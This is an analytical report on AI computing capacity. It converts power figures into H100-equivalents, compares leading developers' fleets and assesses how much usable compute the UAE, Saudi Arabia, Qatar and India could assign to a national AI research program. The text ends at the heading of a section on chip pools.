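IT power is the power that computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other building losses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,275 watts for an H100 and its share of the server, and adds about 14 percent for networking and other equipment, for a total of 1,453 watts. One megawatt of IT power therefore runs 688 H100s. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, needs 2,090 watts but is 2.53 times as fast as an H100, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. A megawatt of the mix of Nvidia chips that OpenAI probably had at the end of 2025 provides about 945 H100-equivalents.

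Part of the uncertainty is about equipment. The chip generation changes the estimate by a factor of almost two, and the 14 percent for networking could be anywhere from zero to 35 percent. The announced figure may also be the power of the whole site, which is typically 1.1 to 1.7 times the IT power. At a 100-megawatt site where that ratio is 1.3, about 77 megawatts reach the computing equipment, enough for 93,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are GB200s but only 53,000 if they are H100s. When neither the chips nor the cooling system is known, a megawatt of site power could supply anywhere from about 400 to 1,100 H100-equivalents.

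A real data center offers some support for the calculated figure of 688 H100s per megawatt. Colossus 1, a Memphis site that Anthropic rents from Elon Musk's SpaceX group, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That is about 733 chips per megawatt.

### How much compute the developers have

The Epoch AI explorer estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, for research, training and inference together.

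| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts (200 megawatts) at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Anthropic's figure is based partly on a memo in which OpenAI, its competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

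All of these fleets must have been much larger by December 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's compute bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the third-quarter bill at nearly $10 billion.

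In 2026, spending is a poor guide to how many chips a company uses. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, or nearly $8 per chip per hour, compared with a going rate of about $2 for an H100 in 2024. The contract may cover more than chips, but some of the growth in spending must reflect higher prices.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times over the past year, which is a safer basis for projection. If OpenAI and Anthropic only kept pace with that growth, they would now have about 4.5 million and 3.1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI could well have more, since its fleet quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

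Plans for the following years are even larger. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio with at least 10 gigawatts of new power infrastructure, as Deutscher reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026). The campus does not count toward late-2026 capacity, because OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and construction will run through 2032. Those 800 megawatts could power GB200s equivalent to almost a million H100s, though the chips available by then will be newer and faster.

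The developers of open-weight models work on a far smaller scale. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu assume that a chip cost between $1.50 and $3 an hour. At those prices, MiniMax's spending would cover an average of 5,400 to 10,700 chips for the full year, and Z.ai's would cover 8,200 to 16,400. The chips are mostly H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, so these counts are also in H100-equivalents. Z.ai's figure is probably too low because it leaves out hardware the company owns.

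Those numbers are also out of date. Z.ai spent $183 million of its $216 million in the second half of that year, so its R&D was already growing very fast. If both developers have since grown in line with the world's computing capacity, they would now have five to six times as much, or 25,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents for R&D. The true figure may be toward the lower end, because only about 10 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and Chinese companies have had trouble getting chips. These two accounts also don't cover Moonshot, which may have needed more for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

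### Three levels of scale

How much compute counts as enough depends on what the government wants to achieve. The figures above support three levels, for December 2026.

| Goal | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Run an agent fleet: 1,400 agents, no experiments | 90 to 2,500 | up to about 2 megawatts |
| Match an open-weight developer's research | 25,000 to 100,000 | 20 to 105 megawatts |
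| Match a frontier laboratory's research | 1.3 to 3 million | 1 to 3 gigawatts |

The formula for agents per chip gives a range of about 35 to 1,000 GB300s for a fleet of 1,400 agents. The low end is the favorable case, with DeepSeek V4 Pro and shorter contexts, and the high end is the long-context case with Kimi K3. The high end is the better guide for research. These figures hold only for new chips, since 2,500 actual H100s would run far fewer agents than 1,000 GB300s.

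The range for an open-weight developer is the estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai, assuming growth at the world's pace since early 2025. The range for a frontier laboratory is based on Epoch AI's 2025 ranges for OpenAI and Anthropic, multiplied by 2.6, with half of OpenAI's compute and 60 percent of Anthropic's counted as R&D, in line with their 2025 split. The power figures assume 945 to 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A whole site would need 10 to 70 percent more power.

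The gap between the agent fleet and the open-weight developer is the most important one for a national program. A cluster of 1,000 GB300s could run as many research agents as a major laboratory has research staff, but this would leave no compute for experiments. Half the chips would provide about 1,300 H100-equivalents for experiments, at most a quarter of what MiniMax used for all its R&D in early 2025. That is enough for useful work on faster code or on adapting an existing model, but probably not enough to improve the general abilities of a model like K3.1 Pro, because testing a change on a model of that size could occupy the whole cluster for weeks.

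Even in the long-context case, 1,400 agents would use only 5 percent of a cluster of 50,000 H100-equivalents, and the rest could run experiments. Adding many more agents would achieve little if the agents' labor and experiments are complements, but if they are substitutes, the program could shift chips from experiments to agents and get ahead of an open-weight developer of the same size. The program could start with a few thousand agents and add more for as long as the results improved, so it would not have to decide in advance.

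So the third premise, that enough chips remain for experiments, holds for a program that aims to keep up with the open-weight developers and has roughly 25,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents available for research. A smaller cluster might be enough if agents turn out to be much better than people at learning from small tests. Unlike those developers, the program can start from weights that someone else has already paid to train. This saves the cost of training one model, but the program must still pay for the research needed to build a better one.

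These thresholds rise as the developers' compute grows. If it keeps growing 2.6 times a year, a program that needs 50,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 will need 130,000 a year later and about 340,000 the year after that. Some data centers take several years to build, and the threshold would rise during that time. Matching a frontier laboratory is much harder than meeting these thresholds. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States, and all countries other than the United States and China have about 18 percent combined. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI alone was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which is more than half as much as those countries have combined.

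## Announced and usable capacity in the Gulf states

The largest sovereign projects are in the Gulf. The campus planned for Abu Dhabi would have 5 gigawatts of capacity, more than two and a half times what OpenAI had worldwide at the end of 2025. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, plans more than 6 gigawatts. Very little of this planned capacity existed in early December 2026, and American companies have first claim on much of what is under construction. The fourth premise, usable capacity, is therefore the hardest for the Gulf states to meet.

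### Five stages of capacity

A chip in a press release has to pass through several stages before a government can give it to a research project.

1. **Announced.** A government or company has published a size, a budget or a list of partners.
2. **Licensed.** The US government has approved the export of the chips.
3. **Under construction.** Workers have started on the buildings or the power connection.
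4. **Operating.** The chips are in place, have power and run jobs.
5. **Free to assign.** The chips are operating and no customer has a claim on them.

Only chips in the last stage count as usable capacity. The order of the stages can vary, because builders often clear land before anyone has approved the chips, and parts of the same campus can be at different stages. Approval usually covers a company rather than a building. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department cleared G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, and Humain to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, or about 88,000 H100-equivalents. The approval doesn't show that either has bought or installed any.

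| Project | Announced size | Furthest stage, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | Announced, apart from the first gigawatt |
| Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt | 1 GW | Under construction (200 MW) |
| Ajman data center, UAE | Probably about 100 MW | Under construction |
| Humain's AMD system, Saudi Arabia | One system | Operating |
| Humain's Nvidia expansion | 84 MW | Probably licensed for the first 14 MW, otherwise announced |
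| Oxagon, Saudi Arabia | 1.5 GW | Under construction (100 MW) |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW | Announced (Humain is seeking a builder) |
| Humain's largest campus | 6 GW | Announced |
| Qai, Qatar | $20 billion | Announced |

No project in the table has publicly documented capacity in the fifth stage.

### The UAE's 5-gigawatt campus

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the computing power as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". (Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft.) So the plan never set aside a large block of chips for the Emirati state to use freely.

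Only the first of the campus's 5 gigawatts has a publicly named user. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1-gigawatt cluster with its first 200 megawatts due in 2026. As part of the same deal, the UAE agreed to invest in OpenAI's American data centers. G42's Talal Al Kaissi said the company was discussing the other 4 gigawatts with American hyperscalers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. If those talks succeed, American companies will use nearly all of the campus.

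The target date for the first 200 megawatts has slipped by about three months so far. In December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi investment fund Mubadala, promised it for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). More than 5,000 people were then working on the site. By September 2026, Khazna, the G42 subsidiary in charge of construction, was aiming for the fourth quarter, according to a Bloomberg story in Al-Eqtisadiah, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that the opening was still expected before the end of the year.

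By early December, there was no public sign that the chips were running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on November 23, lists current power as zero and projects 200 megawatts from December 1. That projection is weak because its newest satellite image is from November 2025, when two buildings were partly complete. Epoch AI extrapolated from there by comparing them with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate. The Ajman building was more than a year late at that point. The first phase could have opened in December as planned, but a delay into 2027 would not be surprising.

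The first phase of Stargate UAE should hold about 100,000 GB300 chips, which Epoch AI converts to 253,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a seventh of OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, and several times what MiniMax or Z.ai probably uses for research. Epoch AI expects the site to reach its full gigawatt around January 2028, with about 2 million H100-equivalents, because later chips will do more work per watt. In October 2025, G42 expected the full cluster to take three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). That would mean completion in late 2028, later than Epoch AI expects.

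The supply of chips could delay it further. Epoch AI cites reports that export agreements let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Humain expects to fit about 300 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips into each megawatt, and at that density the remaining 800 megawatts would take about 240,000 chips. Buying them at 100,000 a year would push completion into 2029. The limit may no longer matter, because the Trump administration has since let G42 buy advanced chips without seeking Washington's approval for each purchase.

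Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced AI models. This access would greatly benefit the UAE, but it's different from having chips to assign, because OpenAI could refuse to let an agency use its models to build a competing model.

#### G42's other clusters

Khazna is also building G42's Ajman site, and Epoch AI's revised date for it is December 2026. If the site has the same capacity and chips as one of the 100-megawatt Abu Dhabi buildings, it would provide about 126,000 H100-equivalents. That would be enough to match an open-weight developer's research at today's scale if the chips were not leased to other customers. But Khazna's business is leasing data centers, so leaving the building empty would be a commercial failure.

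G42 also paid for the Condor Galaxy supercomputers, which the American company Cerebras began building in 2023. They are in the United States and subject to American law, so they add little to what the UAE could do on its own. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud is probably closer to usable capacity, because it is meant for government work. A modest research project could run there alongside the ministries' work.

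### Iranian strikes and the redesign of the campus

Gulf data centers also face a risk of military attack, which planners elsewhere rarely have to consider. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbors that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain after Iran said it had aimed missiles at them.

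Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE. In April its armed forces released a video that included the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map that purported to show the site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

Six people told Reuters the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt project. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering putting some sites underground. The most sensitive ones, such as those with military data, could go inside the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, extra backup power and cooling, and probably blast-resistant concrete. Two of the sources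 expected the first phase to go ahead at its present site with some added protection.

G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" to meet the security standards for infrastructure of this importance. It neither confirmed nor denied the redesign. Both accounts could be true, because construction of the first 200 megawatts can stay on schedule while planners reconsider the rest. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a decision, or how the changes would affect costs and dates.

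Computing capacity spread across several sites would suit a program that improved existing models with many small experiments, but it would make training a new frontier model more difficult. A copy of a large open model such as Kimi K3 fits in a single rack, so research agents could run at ten sites almost as well as at one. Most experiments would also fit inside a single building. A full-scale training run is harder to split because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and the links between distant sites are much slower than those inside a cluster.

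The war could also change who uses the buildings. Winston Ma, an AI investor and New York University professor quoted by Al-Eqtisadiah, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the giant projects could end up as expensive real estate with no servers. OpenAI has already scaled back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad. If it reduced its commitment in Abu Dhabi, the UAE might be able to take over some of the space, but it would still need chips and permission to use them for itself. Khazna said in September that it had seen no slowdown in customer demand.

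### Saudi Arabia's chips and their customers

Humain has a live system with AMD chips, so Saudi Arabia has at least some operating capacity. The system would have to be large to support a research program by itself. The low end of what an open-weight developer probably has for research is 25,000 H100-equivalents. AMD's MI355X, a 2025 chip, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so matching that would take about 10,000 MI355Xs. The MI355X is much slower than a GB300 at running Kimi K3, so 1,400 agents in long sessions would occupy about 5,000 of them.

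Humain's next addition is an 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia, announced in October 2026, which Humain estimates will use about 27,000 chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 megawatts are for an American customer that Humain has not named. The expansion is small compared with the company's earlier announcements, which EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) lists. In May 2025 Nvidia described a plan for up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300s. In November 2025 Humain announced up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the United States.

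Humain did not say in its October announcement whether the 84 megawatts count toward those targets or add to them. Adding up all the announcements could therefore count the same chips two or three times. Humain planned to start installing Blackwell Ultra chips, which include the GB300, in the last quarter of 2026. This suggests that the 18,000-chip supercomputer was not yet running 17 months after Nvidia described it.

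Oxagon, the Neom development's industrial city on the Red Sea, has a similar history. In February 2025 Neom and the developer DataVolt signed an agreement for a data center whose first phase would have 1.5 gigawatts running by 2028. Humain and DataVolt have started work on 100 megawatts, which they expect to be available in 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The 100 megawatts are part of a 360-megawatt phase, and 1.5 gigawatts is now the planned size of the whole campus. The capacity due by 2028 has therefore fallen by more than nine-tenths.

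Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, wants up to half of that first block. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts and a phased opening from the last quarter of 2027, somewhat earlier than MEED's date. Nebius rents computing to other companies, so a Saudi ministry could in theory become its customer, though the ministry would have to compete with others for the chips.

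Two more projects are at an earlier stage. Humain is looking for a contractor to build a 100-megawatt data center at Al-Saad in Riyadh, with an option to double it, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Humain has also chosen a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6-gigawatt campus. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) describes the arrangement as early contractor involvement, meaning the builder joins during design, so most of the 6 gigawatts will not have chips for a long time.

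American cloud companies are also expanding in Saudi Arabia. Amazon plans up to 50 megawatts by 2028 in what it calls the country's first AI zone, as part of its cooperation with Humain. Microsoft scheduled its data centers in eastern Saudi Arabia to open in November 2026. These projects add to the country's computing power, but the companies will sell that capacity to their own customers.

### From 84 megawatts to the chips the state could assign

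The Nvidia expansion is a good case for tracing a headline figure to usable chips because its chip counts, dates and largest customer are public. EconoTimes, citing The National, reports that it has two parts. The first is 14 megawatts of B300s, about 6,000 chips. The second is 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin systems, about 21,000 chips. Of those 70 megawatts, 50 are for the American customer and 20 are for Humain's own cloud service.

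| Step | Megawatts left | Chips left |
|---|---|---|
| Announced expansion | 84 | 27,000 |
| Subtract the American customer's share | 34 | 12,000 |
| Subtract the Vera Rubin chips due in July or August 2027 | 14 | 6,000 |
| Subtract B300s not yet installed | 0 to 14 | 0 to 6,000 |
| Subtract chips that Humain's other customers use | Unknown | Fewer than 6,000 |

The second row assumes that the Vera Rubin chips are divided in proportion to power, so 20 of the 70 megawatts would hold 6,000 of the 21,000 chips. Both Vera Rubin projects depended on final agreements in October. The range in the fourth row is wide because Humain gave only the quarter in which installation was to begin.

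If all 6,000 B300s were running, they would provide about 15,000 H100-equivalents. Humain says the expansion is meant to give companies and developers more computing access, so paying customers will presumably use a large part of it. If they took half, which is a guess, the state could assign the other 3,000 chips, a ninth of the number announced.

Three thousand B300s would still be useful. About 1,000 of them could run about 1,400 Kimi K3 agents in long sessions, and the other 2,000 would provide 5,000 H100-equivalents for experiments. That is close to the low estimate of MiniMax's average research compute in the year to September 2025. The project would be a respectable small laboratory by 2025 standards, but well below the level of an open-weight developer at the end of 2026.

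Humain's capacity would grow in the summer of 2027 if its 20 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips arrive on time. Epoch AI's projection for Stargate UAE implies about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the chips that will fill its later buildings. At that rate, Humain's 20 megawatts would add 44,000, bringing its total to about 59,000 before customers took their share. That total would be within the present range for an open-weight developer, 25,000 to 100,000. But if those developers kept growing at the recent worldwide pace, the range would rise to about 47,000 to 190,000 by August 2027, and Humain would have to keep about 80% of its chips for research to reach the low end.

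### Qatar

US export rules cap Qatar's chip purchases, but Qatar has built less capacity than the cap allows and could stay far below it for years. The telecom company Ooredoo offers an AI cloud on Nvidia chips inside the country. Qatar has nothing comparable to the Abu Dhabi buildings or the work at Oxagon.

Qatar's main plan comes from Qai, an AI company owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund. In December 2025 Qai and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture for AI infrastructure in Qatar and some other countries. At Epoch AI's estimate of Stargate UAE's cost, about $38 million per megawatt, that would buy about 530 megawatts. But the partners have not committed to spending all of the money in Qatar, and a budget is a weaker commitment than a building contract. Qatar might already be able to run a modest number of agents on Ooredoo's chips, if they are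 recent ones. What it could run by 2028 depends on decisions that Qai and Brookfield have not made public.

### Power as a limit

The first phase of Stargate UAE shouldn't strain the country's electricity supply. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a newswire release, uses an estimate of 140 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GB300 chips. The planned 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 racks, which would draw 196 megawatts. Cooling and other overhead add 18 percent in a modern Emirati design, for a total of about 236 megawatts. At full load for a year, the phase would use 2.1 terawatt-hours, or 1.2 percent of the UAE's 2025 electricity consumption.

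The real overhead could be higher, because chips are hard to cool in a desert and Epoch AI's *Data centers* gives a range of 20 to 50 percent for overhead at 99 large sites. But those sites typically consume only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because chips are sometimes idle and need maintenance.

At full load, the whole campus, with 5 gigawatts of chips, would use about 52 terawatt-hours a year, or 30 percent of national demand in 2025. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) gives a similar figure of a quarter, which fits a campus running at about 85 percent of capacity. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, expected all the data centers in the UAE to use only about 6 terawatt-hours in 2030. The full Stargate cluster alone would use more than 7 at 70 percent of capacity. Either the forecast did not include the campus or Wood Mackenzie expected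 most of it to open after 2030.

Annual electricity totals also don't show whether the grid can deliver enough power on August nights, when air conditioners are running and solar panels produce nothing. The American and Emirati plan calls for nuclear and gas power as well as solar, and gas plants can run at night. Still, several more gigawatts of steady demand would require new plants or large batteries, which take years to plan and build.

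Saudi Arabia is working on its grid connections before it has the chips to use them. On November 8, Humain signed two loan agreements with the state's National Infrastructure Fund for up to $667 million. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $373 million will pay for substations and power lines to serve as much as 1 gigawatt of computing equipment. The other loan, of up to $293 million, is for about 25 megawatts of chips. Nexithon Technologies interprets this as a bet that grid connections will soon be scarcer than chips. Building the grid connections first makes sense in any case, because a substation can take years to build, while a company with money and an export license can get chips much sooner. The 1-gigawatt figure in the loan agreement is therefore the capacity of the grid connections, not of the computers.

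### Money as a limit

Published cost estimates for Stargate UAE differ by a factor of almost four. Reuters gives $30 billion for the full gigawatt, Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion, and IT Business Net reports up to $10 billion. The $10 billion figure seems too low for the whole cluster and may cover only part of it, since Epoch AI estimates $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts alone. The two higher estimates imply $30 million to $38 million per megawatt, most of it for equipment that will be out of date within a few years.

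Abu Dhabi can probably afford this. Its investment company MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals in July 2026, although MGX can invest that money anywhere in the world and some of it came from other investors. The war has made international investors more cautious. An adviser to data center operators in the region told Bloomberg that some were continuing almost as before, while others preferred to wait.

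Humain's funding looks small next to its plans. In September it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for data centers. At $38 million per megawatt, that would pay for about 66 megawatts, while 6 gigawatts would cost about $230 billion. If Humain borrowed three dollars for each dollar from investors, it could build about 260 megawatts. That is more than its existing 84-megawatt expansion and the first block at Oxagon combined, but only 4 percent of the 6 gigawatts. The oil company Aramco also supports Humain and owns 49 percent of it, so Humain could raise far more if the government made that a priority.

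The Al-Saad contract and the chip loan cover only part of the cost of usable capacity. The contract is worth about $1 billion for 100 megawatts, or $10 million per megawatt for design and construction. If the full cost is similar to that of Stargate UAE, chips and other equipment for the building would cost almost $3 billion more. At the same cost per megawatt, 25 megawatts would cost roughly $950 million, and the $293 million chip loan covers less than a third of that. Humain or its customers would have to pay the difference.

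Financing also affects how much capacity stays free. Developers often get bank loans by signing long leases with well-known tenants, so the easiest way for Humain to finance a building is to lease most of it to other organizations. A government that wanted to keep the chips for its own research would have to pay for them without that rent.

### What each country could do now and in 2028

The UAE can probably run a fleet of 1,400 research agents today. Running them in long sessions takes about 1,000 GB300s, less than 3 percent of the 35,000 that G42 had approval to buy in November 2025, and the government's own cloud could supply part of the capacity. The evidence is indirect, since neither G42 nor the government has published a count of free chips. For the same reason, there's no good evidence that the state could match an open-weight developer's research. G42's approved chips would be enough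 for that if they were all installed and idle, which is unlikely.

Saudi Arabia is in a similar position. Its AMD system and first B300s could probably support an agent fleet together, but even with all 6,000 B300s, the country would have less compute than an open-weight developer unless the AMD system turned out to be very large.

The compute threshold will be much higher in 2028. If developers' compute keeps growing 2.6 times a year, an open-weight developer will have 170,000 to 680,000 H100-equivalents for research in December 2028, and a frontier laboratory will have 9 million to 20 million.

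On the current plans, Stargate UAE would have about 2 million H100-equivalents by then. That is as much as a frontier laboratory uses for research today, but less than a quarter of what one would need at the end of 2028. The plans also give the cluster to OpenAI. To match the smallest open-weight developers, the state would have to keep about 8 percent of it or find the same capacity at Ajman or elsewhere. The 35,000 chips that G42 could buy under its 2025 approval would cover only about half of that. The UAE would therefore host far more AI computing than any other Gulf state, but the chips available to the state might be enough only for an agent fleet and some small experiments.

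Saudi Arabia could have more uncommitted capacity because fewer tenants have signed up. If Humain completes the 84-megawatt expansion, the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon and the 100 megawatts at Al-Saad by the end of 2028, and the American customer and Nebius take 50 megawatts each, 184 megawatts would remain. At the rates above, this would provide about 390,000 H100-equivalents, or 260,000 to 325,000 if the announced figures include cooling. That would match the compute an open-weight developer uses for research. If Al-Saad were delayed until 2029, the total would drop to about 170,000, the bottom of the range for such a developer, and one new tenant at Oxagon would push it below that range.

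Humain has every commercial reason to find that tenant, and it has two years to do so.

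## Public chip pools in India and South Korea

India and South Korea have spent public money on chips for their own startups, universities and ministries, so, unlike in the Gulf, no American tenant has first claim on them. Many of these chips were idle in 2026, which should make them easier to reassign. The harder problem, especially in India, is that the chips are scattered among many companies and many are old.

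### How the IndiaAI Mission works

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 as a five-year program with a budget of ₹103.7 billion, about $1.25 billion at the time. The government doesn't buy most of the chips. It holds tenders in which cloud companies offer chips that they own or promise to buy. The lowest bid for each type of chip sets the price, and ten companies agreed to match those prices in the first round, according to Agrawal (2025), in *10 Firms Set To Provide 14K GPUs*. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of AI chip that Nvidia makes.)

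Approved companies keep their chips and rent them out through a government website, the IndiaAI Compute Portal. If the lowest bidder can't fill an order, the next lowest gets the chance, according to Convergence Now.

The government pays about 40 percent of the rent and the user pays the rest, according to veda.ng, a personal site that compiles parliamentary and press figures on the mission. PIB's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) lists ₹153 an hour as the lowest on-demand bid for an H100. The 40 percent subsidy lowers that to ₹92, or about a dollar, which is the H100 price in Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). Officials more often quote an average of ₹65 an hour, but that includes much weaker chips. A B200 costs ₹323 an hour before the subsidy.

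### What the official count includes

| Date | Chips | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10,000 | The first target |
| February 2025 | 18,693 | Offers from the first ten qualified bidders |
| May 2025 | 34,333 | Approved offers after two rounds |
| March 2026 | 38,231 | Chips "onboarded" to the portal |
| Planned | 58,000 | The March 2026 pool plus 20,000 |

The IndiaAI Mission had onboarded 38,231 GPUs by March 2026, the latest exact official count, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). An onboarded chip is one that an approved company has agreed to rent out through the portal. The mission did not necessarily cause anyone to buy it, since bidders had already installed 14,461 of the first 18,693 chips, according to a minister's reply in the Rajya Sabha, *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025).

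Other promised chips took a while to be installed. By mid-2025, companies had installed a little over 17,000 chips from the first two rounds, about half of what the government had announced in May, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. Two first-round winners, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, reportedly had not yet installed theirs.

An undated table from IndiaAI, the agency in charge, lists the types of chip that 14 companies offered. Its total is higher than the official count, presumably because not all the chips offered are on the portal yet.

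| Chip | Number offered | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16,496 | 16,500 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8,192 | 18,600 |
| Nvidia H200 | 7,916 | 7,900 |
| Google Trillium | 5,548 | 5,100 |
| Nvidia L40S, L4 and A100 | 4,257 | 1,100 |
| AMD, Intel and Amazon chips | 2,672 | 2,100 |
| Total | 45,081 | 51,000 |

With the same mix, the official 38,231 chips would equal about 44,000 H100s. This estimate depends heavily on the B200s, all of which come from one company, Yotta Data Services. If Yotta has not installed them, the estimate is closer to 34,000.

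Users are using only a minority of these chips. The Economic Times, which veda.ng cites, obtained a letter in which IndiaAI told its providers they had committed 33,099 chips. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them, and end users were running 7,418, or 22 percent of the total. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the low use to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money.

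Demand was still weak in October. A senior official told Business Standard that India did not have enough users and that providers needed to be able to sell to anyone in the world at commercial rates (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). Providers may therefore sell idle capacity to foreign customers before the government finds a use for it.

In February 2026, the mission announced plans for 20,000 more chips, which would bring the total to 58,000, according to Elets eGov. Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* (2026) mentions a national target of 100,000 by the end of the year. That target now looks out of reach, since the portal still listed about 38,000 in July and the latest tender is for only 10,000.

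### Who gets chips in India

Startups, universities, researchers and government bodies can apply through the portal. Officials consider whether the applicant is eligible, how many hours it wants and how much subsidy it needs, and they review large requests more closely, according to Business Standard (2026). Some critics say the process is too close to first come, first served. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 came from government entities, so a ministry that wanted to run research agents could apply like any other user.

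Most projects are small. The Indian government had approved 237 by August and given them 9.3 million chip-hours in total, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). A chip running all year provides 8,760 hours, so the average project received the equivalent of four or five chips for a year.

The mission gave the company Sarvam AI 4,096 H100s for six months to build an Indian language model. That is about 18 million chip-hours, nearly twice the total for the 237 projects, so that total can't include Sarvam. The government covered 40 percent of the ₹2.47 billion bill. In return, it may take a 1 to 2 percent stake in Sarvam, which a funding round valued at $1.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. Sarvam has since released models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights.

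Indian Infrastructure also lists 200 chips at Yotta for Bhashini, the government's translation service, and a further 2,592 for other work.

The mission's money seems to have gone mostly to companies like Sarvam. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* gives total subsidies of ₹13.3 billion. At Sarvam's rate of about ₹138 an hour, the subsidies would buy 96 million chip-hours even if they paid the whole rent, ten times what the 237 projects received. The 20 teams the mission has chosen to build national models probably account for most of the rest. The mission had received only ₹4 billion from the treasury by February 2026, so it had promised much of this money but not yet paid it.

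Rule changes would give the government more direct control. In the latest round, which covers 10,000 chips, the government will buy five years of computing time from the winning companies and distribute it to applicants. At the earlier average price of about ₹115 an hour per chip, this would cost ₹50 billion, almost half of the mission's whole budget. The government would then hold a large block of computing time itself and wouldn't have to wait for users to rent from the providers.

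The Indian government has also ordered its own machine for a data center in Delhi, with a speed of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion calculations a second). That is probably equal to 550 to 1,100 H100s, depending on which kind of calculation the government is counting.

### Why a pool is not a cluster

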